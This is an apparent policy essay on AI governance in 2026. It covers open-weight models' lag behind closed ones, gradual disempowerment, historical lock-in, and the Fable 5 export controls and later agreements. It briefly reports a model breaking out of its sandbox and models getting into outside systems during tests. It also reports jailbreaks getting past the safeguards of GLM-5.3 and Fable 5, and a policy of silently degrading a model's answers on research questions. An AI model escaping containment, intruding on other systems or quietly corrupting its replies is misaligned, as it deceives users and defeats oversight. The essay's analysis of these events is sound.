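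But adoption isn't slow everywhere. An AI company doesn't need approval from a hospital board or licensing authority to use its own model, and the people who invent a method can be using the product the same week. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that within a year or two each frontier developer's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. Anthropic is more cautious about where this leads. It says that AI able to build its own successors without people is not here yet and "not inevitable". Still, if AI research speeds up while everyone else adopts at the usual pace, the companies could have a far more dangerous system before most hospitals have finished installing an old one.

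Attackers don't wait for approval either. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Slow adoption made things worse here, because it left users without the fixes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar point from Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

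These examples are stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale than against their advice to build resilience. A browser that updated itself within an hour would have been safer no matter which model the attackers used, so the argument for resilience still holds even if AI changes some things very suddenly.

### Harm without a bad deployment

Careful testing before each release might not help if the harm comes from systems that work as intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the world without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner.

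They start from two reasons why economies and governments serve people tolerably well today: people push them to, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and neither can run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative.

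If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that reason fades. Deliberate pressure weakens too, since strikes have little effect when nobody needs the workers. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and countries will face similar pressure from their rivals.

Fixing a problem in one part of society can create one in another. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They also expect companies to use their new wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder to change course.

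In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but lose their say over what happens. Measured economic growth would be excellent, so the loss would be easy to miss. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

This is a problem for iterative deployment as well as for the proposal to focus on first deployments. OpenAI's method works when people can recognize a failure, as they could when the model broke out of its sandbox. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, each step looks like a success to the company or ministry that takes it, and each leaves people with less power to reverse the next one.

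It is much less clear what a group should do instead. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They admit that the more such rules cost, the more reason companies have to evade them, and that countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

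*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Someone who expects sharp change could use this assumption to challenge the argument. If progress is uninterrupted, a system able to take over may arrive while wages and votes still matter a lot, before the gradual process can finish.

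Even a gradual loss could have a few decisive moments near the start. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that near-term choices might determine whether the world takes a path that leads inevitably to such an outcome. A country's first decision to fund itself mainly from AI profits could be such a choice, and it would be made in a finance ministry, without a launch that people could watch.

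### How long the leader stays ahead

A deployment is less likely to be decisive if many others can do the same soon after. The best public evidence on this comes from comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

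The gap in cybersecurity seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability in October 2026. GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models with 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models scored 171, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

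Other estimates come from the British government's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*), its American counterpart CAISI (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

| Source and date | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
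| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can handle | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

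The tests differ too much to show a trend. Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of end date. Barry counted up to mid-October, several weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. Counting only up to its release would give a figure closer to five months.

Other closed models are much closer to the leader than this. On Epoch AI's general index in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. A rule that held back only one of these companies would therefore gain very little time.

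The public figures may also understate the leader's advantage because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a system in-house for six months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after its release, the company has had that level of ability to itself for nine months, unless a rival also reached it privately.

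### What the months are worth

Suppose governments bar every closed developer from releasing models with a certain ability for six months, and the best open-weight developer, which the rule doesn't cover, is three months behind. The rule delays that ability by three months. For the other three, it only keeps the closed versions off the market while people download the open one. In general, a restriction delays an ability by its own length or by the followers' lag, whichever is shorter. The delay could be a little longer than this if followers learn by studying the leader's public models, because withholding those models would slow the followers too.

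On these figures, restricting the first deployment would delay general abilities by about three months and cyberattack abilities by perhaps six. A group could work for a year to win such a restriction and gain a delay shorter than that. The restriction is worth the effort only if it gives people time to build defences or also binds the followers.

Anthropic tried to use the time for defence. In April 2026 it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found the ten thousand vulnerabilities mentioned earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* how this head start ended about five months later, when GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities. In their simulated tests for Anthropic, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Nobody can now recall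 the model's weights. Attacks with GLM-5.3 may also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

Five months is a lot to gain from one decision about one release, so the episode counts in favour of focusing on first deployments. But slow patching limited how much those months helped.

Binding the followers is harder. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai chose to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners access first. This shows a follower may hold back without a rule requiring it, but two weeks is short. The American government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, much of which is secret, didn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web. Mozilla, which favours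 open AI, wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. In any case, an American law has little power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights for anyone to download.

### Who has the system in the meantime

A company that withholds a powerful model from everyone else may still use it internally. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and long-standing advocate of open AI, complained about this in a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026). Howard proposed that the company with the top-ranked model should promise not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access. He said Anthropic was doing the reverse by using its best model for its own research and hindering others who tried to do the same. In his view, this would both advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

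Howard was referring to limits that Anthropic had announced for its Claude Fable 5 model. The model would become less effective on certain AI research questions, and users would not be told. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison, a software developer, disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research its maker doesn't want. He later noted that Anthropic had withdrawn the policy after an outcry from researchers.

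Howard's rule would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing, though he claims it would "by definition". If all the other companies can use the best model, one of them will probably build a better one. The lead would change hands more often, but the frontier would keep advancing. The rule is therefore a better remedy for concentrated power than for rapid progress. That may be acceptable to Howard, who says he doesn't want a slowdown.

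People who fear a sudden loss of control would reply that sharing such a model also helps the most careless developers, and they would rather have outsiders check what the leader does with it. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't justify a campaign that only tries to delay sales, because the leader then keeps its best research model to itself for several months and may come out further ahead. A group that asks a company to postpone a release should therefore also ask for limits on internal use, or at least for someone outside the company to see what the model is doing there.

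### Whether a few months could be decisive

Those who expect sharp change accept that followers are only months behind. They think a few months could still be decisive, because the same delay can mean a larger gap in ability as progress speeds up. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Stix and colleagues assumed, a company three months ahead has algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient as its follower's (3<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 1.32). If AI does much of the research and the yearly gain rises to ninefold, the same lead makes them about 1.7 times as efficient. At 81-fold, it would make them three times as efficient, the same advantage as a full year's lead at the original pace.

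Raschka's scores are weak evidence of this. Ergo trails Kimi by 14 points, and Kimi trails the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, by 31, yet each gap corresponds to about three months of progress by closed models. That would mean the frontier moved roughly twice as fast in the autumn as in the summer. But models improve in jumps, and a point may not represent the same improvement at every level.

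A bigger lead matters only if the company can use it. A company with better algorithms might find security holes that no one else can find, or persuade a government to shut out its rivals, and its advantage might then outlast the three months. Otherwise the followers get the same ability a little later and the lead fades. The followers can also speed up their own research in the same way, as long as they can buy or download good enough models.

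The dispute also affects which preparations are sensible. The best argument Forethought can find for planning around a sudden leap is that few others would be ready for one, so a small group's work might matter more. It rejects this argument, partly because in practice people often don't seem well placed to help in that situation. It also thinks people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough, so the world could change fast even without a leap inside a laboratory.

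Some future observations would help to show who is right:

| What to watch | Would favour the gradual view | Would favour the view that a few deployments are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in new models | The worst ones resemble milder faults in earlier models | Serious new ones keep appearing after a model has passed its tests |
| Use outside AI companies | Hospitals and courts take years to adopt even very good systems | Whole industries change within months of one release |
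| AI research | AI writes nearly all the code, but progress doesn't speed up much | Each generation of models arrives faster and with less human work |
| Human influence | People lose income and political power over many years while AI works as intended | People keep both until one system, or its owners, takes them away |
| Lead time | Followers stay a few months behind and can do the same things | The leader's advantage grows with each model |

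The last of these would be hard to see from outside. If a leader stopped selling its best models and used them only for its own research, Raschka's method would compare open-weight models with old products, and the gap could appear to close while it was actually growing. A group would need to know when each company began using its best model internally, and how long it waited before letting anyone else use it, to notice this.

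## Whether early choices last, in older technologies and in the AI releases of 2026

Rivals may match a new model within months, but the rules and habits that form around its release could last much longer. One reason for focusing on first deployments was that later rules might follow the pattern of the first. If companies and governments can easily reverse what they decided in the early weeks, that period matters much less.

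In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and laws depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. It was an ideal time to plan for traffic jams and exhaust fumes, but the commission's members didn't know they needed to.

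Collingridge's dilemma is an argument both for and against acting when a technology is first used, because that is when people have the most power to change it but know the least about its effects. He didn't expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma, so he advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong. How much the first decisions matter therefore depends on how quickly they become hard to reverse. An early choice is locked in when it has become very hard to reverse, and the degree of lock-in varied widely among older technologies.

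### Naval reactors in civilian power stations

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and helps to sustain the chain reaction. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this is largely because the US Navy developed them first. Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor small enough to fit in a submarine, and light water suited that purpose. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955.

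By then the American government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to show other countries that atomic energy had peaceful uses. The navy's type of reactor was the furthest along, so Rickover's team adapted it for a plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants to power companies at low fixed prices, taking losses to win orders. Britain, France and Canada had developed other designs, but France gave up its own in favour of light water at the end of that decade.

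The mechanism is learning by doing, which can let a design with a head start beat a better one. In an invented example, each doubling of experience with a design cuts the cost of a plant by 10%. The first plant of design A costs 100 and the first plant of design B costs 90, so B is always cheaper for the same amount of experience. But a navy has already paid for eight plants of design A, so the ninth costs only about 72. Any buyer who wants just one plant, such as a power company, will therefore choose A. If buyers all switched to B, each of the first seven plants would cost more than if they had stayed with A, the eighth would cost the same, and B would be cheaper only from the ninth onward.

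Cowan reported that many engineers considered light water the inferior technology, but nobody can know how the other designs would have done with the same money and practice. The early choice clearly lasted. The navy made it before the first civilian power station existed, for reasons that had little to do with generating cheap electricity. A group that waited for Shippingport to open would have been several years too late to influence the choice. Similarly, an AI company's methods for controlling its in-house systems could end up in hospitals and ministries simply because they already worked.

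### The keyboard that may not have been a mistake

The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of lock-in with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The layout dates from the 1870s, when a typewriter's metal arms jammed if neighbouring ones struck in quick succession. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout, so both kept using it after the jamming problem went away. David thought the layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 was much faster, and cited US Navy experiments in which the gains repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

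Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the navy study badly designed and poorly documented. Dvorak had been the navy's expert on such matters during the war, and he stood to gain from his patent. In a more careful government test in 1956, ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They and a group of QWERTY typists then trained further, and the QWERTY group improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded there was no good evidence that the world had chosen the wrong keyboard.

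QWERTY lasted, but people disagree about whether users were stuck with it or just had no good reason to change. The answer matters to a governance group because it gains little by preventing a really bad rule that people would abandon once they saw the harm. Liebowitz and Margolis make a reasonable argument that someone will usually pay to replace a much worse product. An employer, for example, would keep the profit from having faster typists. The argument works less well for safety rules, because most of the benefit of a safer rule goes to people other than the company that pays for it.

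### Rules that biologists adopted and then relaxed

The Asilomar Conference had a different outcome. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. They also agreed that scientists should still postpone a few experiments. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, issued guidelines based on these conclusions.

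The strictest rules did not last long. As experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared, NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments were exempt. It could do this without a new law, and researchers wanted the change. But the system for making the rules survived. American universities still have biosafety committees that review this sort of research, and NIH still publishes guidelines.

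Asilomar is therefore encouraging for anyone who worries about locking in the wrong rules too early, but it shows only that strict rules can be loosened. If the experiments had turned out to be more dangerous than expected, NIH would have had to tighten the rules against the wishes of researchers and the first biotechnology companies. For AI, the question is often whether a government can tighten a rule that began light, and Asilomar provides little evidence about that.

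### Mythos Preview and the order that followed it

The AI releases of 2026 show what happened to some early choices over eight months. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) recounts the first, Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The trusted defenders in its programme, Project Glasswing, had only a temporary head start, but Anthropic restricted access again with its next top model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company released that model in two versions on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

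By then the US government had adopted a similar idea. President Trump signed an order on AI security on June 2. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks. The first was to design a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

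The 30 days are a maximum and come before the limited release, so a participating company might show the government its model well before the public can use it. But the order does not provide for government access before internal deployment, and a company could use a model in-house for months before the 30 days began.

Trump's stated reason was that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises new national security concerns. He promised not to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation, and specified in the order that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of their release.

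Mythos Preview probably influenced the order, given the focus on cyberattacks and the early access for trusted partners. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had spent the past ten weeks working closely with the government as officials developed this approach, which puts the start around April 21. There were other pressures too. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) describes months of infighting in Washington and an earlier draft with a much longer review. Someone who wanted a longer review would have needed to influence that argument in the spring, before there was an order to comment on.

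Executive orders are also easy to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks resemble those in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The government's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which also gave it access to major models before release, were more durable. Anthropic says its work with the government on such testing began nearly two years ago. The companies and the government's testers continued to work together after the order was revoked, much as the biosafety committees outlasted the rules they began with.

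### Nineteen days without Fable

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that took effect immediately. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the two models. The law firm calls the step unprecedented.

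The order did not forbid Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged on, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the models had hundreds of millions of users.

The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government's stated reason was broader. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick warned in his letter, which Reuters obtained, that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic complained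 that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new. It reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If so, taking Fable 5 off the market removed very little danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though others could repeat the comparison if they had the Amazon report. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old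 and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. 9to5Mac reported, from Lutnick's letter ending the controls, that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future releases. Anthropic also publicly promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to make staff available to help test them.

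The release clearly caused this intervention, since the government acted against two named models because of a finding about one of them. More testing before the release may not have prevented the intervention. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had already helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic had warned that some jailbreaks were inevitable, but it and the government had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market.

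The executive order also did not prevent the Commerce Department from requiring a licence ten days later. Trump had written that the order's section on frontier models did not authorise licensing, but elsewhere in the order he left agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and the department used its powers over exports. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether those powers cover merely using an AI model, and lifting the controls did not settle the question.

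OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice. A company that has just seen the government take a rival's best models away may find such a request hard to refuse. But companies also have their own reasons to start with a limited release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't tell how much the request changed OpenAI's plans. The limits were temporary, and by October OpenAI's leading model was GPT-6 Astra.

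### A framework that only some companies have seen

The framework that Trump ordered in June was supposed to replace this improvisation with a regular process. In early July the government was negotiating with companies over tests, timetables and who would get access to new models, and an announcement seemed possible within days. At the end of the month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed basic uncertainties, including what counts as a frontier model and whether the review is really voluntary. Officials met the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not reveal what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A few days later it hosted the largest companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

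*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else has to guess what it contains.

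This could happen because a large company that knows where the threshold lies can schedule its training, testing and launch around the review. A small company that hopes to sell a strong security model doesn't know whether officials will want to see it first, how long they will take, or whether refusing will lead to a letter like Anthropic's. The large company may also help choose which outside organisations get its model early, and those organisations may become its customers.

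On the other hand, the extra scrutiny falls mainly on the most capable models, and large companies build nearly all of those. A small developer whose models are well below the threshold might avoid the process. Outsiders can't tell which effect is bigger without seeing the text.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the documents in August and later sued. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government responded to the lawsuit on October 30 by refusing to release any part of the 30 records it had found. One of them is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. To withhold it, the government claimed three exemptions from the freedom of information law, which cover classified national security information, information that another law protects, and privileged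 communications within the government.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its cyber tests, companies could train their models to get the scores they wanted, and attackers might learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Those risks are a much weaker reason to hide how a company enters the process, how long the review takes or what happens if it refuses. The last exemption also looks odd for a framework that officials had previewed to private companies, although the companies may have seen a different version.

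Trump ordered the framework a week before Fable 5 came out, so the release can't have caused it, though the argument over Fable 5 may well have affected its contents. The framework was still unpublished in early November, when The Information ran *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't compare what officials agreed in August with what they were doing by the end of the year, and a bad rule could last simply because the people who would object don't know about it.

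### One agreement with two names

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement that news reports call by two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives as the title of the signed document. The date, signatories and contents are the same under both names.

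Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well.
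4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all these people and makes sure problems get fixed.

The first layer could matter more than the 30-day window in the executive order, because it covers training and applies even without a release. A company that takes it seriously will also monitor the systems it uses only in-house.

But the agreement has no penalties. TechSpot adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish what they find. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint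 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

By early August, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed at least one incident in which their models got into outside systems, so the agreement took roughly two months. Several of these incidents happened during tests. No single release led to the agreement, and someone watching only for launches would have missed much of what led up to it.

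### What was left by December

The steps differ a good deal in how long their effects lasted.

| Step in 2026 | What remained by early December | What a release had to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos Preview, April | The practice of giving trusted partners the less restricted model first | It was itself a decision about a release |
| Executive Order 14409, June | The testing process and framework it set in motion | Mythos Preview came first and probably influenced it |
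| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Anthropic's promises to the government, but not the controls | Fable 5's release and the Amazon report caused them |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Probably nothing except the precedent | The government made its request about this release |
| Voluntary framework, August | A document that the public could not read in early November | Trump ordered it before Fable 5 came out |
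| Joint Commitment, September | Six signatures, with no public way to check compliance | Incidents, many of them in testing, mattered more |

The direct restrictions on models were brief. The arrangements between companies and officials lasted longer, and early government access seems to be the most durable. It began with the testing agreements, survived a change of president, and appeared in the June order and in Anthropic's promises. In December Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argued that governments should make testing before release mandatory for the most advanced models. This is some evidence that later rules follow earlier ones, but the pattern started with a quiet agreement made before any of the 2026 releases. Early access may also be such an obvious idea that people would keep returning to it without an early example to copy.

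None of this shows lock-in. A choice that has lasted six months may have become hard to change, or nobody may have tried to change it. Economists were still arguing about whether the keyboard layout was locked in more than a century after its invention, and the strict Asilomar rules would have looked permanent after six months, though they were later relaxed. One country's experience in one year also can't show what other governments would do, especially since this government used one-page agreements and sudden orders unusually often.

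A better test would be an attempt to reverse these choices, such as a future president cancelling the June order or a large company refusing to show the government its next model. If early access continued anyway because buyers and insurers had come to expect it, the choices of 2026 would look much more like the reactors. They would look more like the Asilomar rules if the company released its model without trouble and others followed.

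### How the year bears on the four views

People who favour focusing on first deployments can point to June as evidence. In 18 days, a few officials and one company's staff settled important questions, including what Anthropic would promise about future releases. Someone in those meetings with a good proposal might have achieved more than in several ordinary years. But few people could take part. The government did not publish its order, and even Anthropic learned of it only at the end of a Friday. The most influential outsiders were probably Amazon's researchers, who had a concrete finding, worked for a large company partnered with Anthropic, and needed no advance notice of the crisis.

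The events of the same weeks support the case for early preparation at least as strongly. The Commerce Department wanted to keep a model away from foreign intelligence services, but the tool it used also cut off American hospitals and programmers. Anthropic said that day that it would accept a government power to block unsafe deployments if the law required a fair and transparent process. With such a law, officials could have demanded a fix to the safeguard while most users kept their access. The only part of the response that had been prepared was the working relationship between Anthropic and CAISI, and it seems to have helped, since CAISI's researchers were able to test the new safeguard within the 18 days. The episode also supports the AI Futures Project's point that a government can act without much preparation, though the action in this case was crude.

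People who doubt that any few deployments are decisive can point out that no restriction on a particular model lasted long, and that newer models soon made some of the arguments out of date. They can also cite the September agreement, which followed an accumulation of incidents at several companies. June 12 is harder for them to explain, because the government responded to a release by using export law in a way it never had before, which makes it hard to describe that release as just one in a long series. They could reply that some other model would have provoked the same response by autumn, which is plausible but impossible to check.

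The evidence on blind spots is mixed. The government deliberately kept the framework secret, and more than 25 organisations could not change that by pointing out the harm. The lack of a standard for jailbreaks was closer to an oversight. Companies had known for years that people would get round their safeguards, but they had not agreed on a shared scale of severity, even though one would have suited both them and the government.

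After the controls ended, Anthropic said it had started drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. A small group with some knowledge of computer security could have proposed a similar scale in 2025, and Lutnick's officials could then have used it to assess the Amazon report before they wrote their letter.

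## Whether a crunch period can be recognised and used in time

A severity scale for jailbreaks would have been useful whenever the crisis came, but much of what a small governance group can offer, such as advice on whether to deploy a particular system, is useful only for a short time. The group has to recognise that the time has come, reach somebody who can act, and finish its work before that person decides. In June 2026 the time was easy to recognise, because two of the world's best models had disappeared from the market. The group then had 18 days to reach a decision-maker and finish the work.

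### Smoke without an alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people won't agree that the time to act has come. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it, apparently because the actors' calm made it seem harmless.

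Yudkowsky expects plenty of signs before AGI arrives, but none that works like a fire alarm. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, since most alarms are drills or faults, but it lets people leave without looking foolish because they all know the others have heard it too. He expects every sign of AGI to be open to argument, and even the people building the technology may misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

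If Yudkowsky is right, a group can still decide that a critical deployment is near and change its plans. Persuading a minister to act is harder, because the minister has to believe the deployment is near and be able to say so to colleagues without looking foolish.

### How the forecasters were caught out

The AI Futures Project watches for such signs full-time. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. On August 16, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had shortened only slightly and that they were somewhat more confident in them.

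Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

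The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale is a speed-up of about 1.7 times (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74). In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

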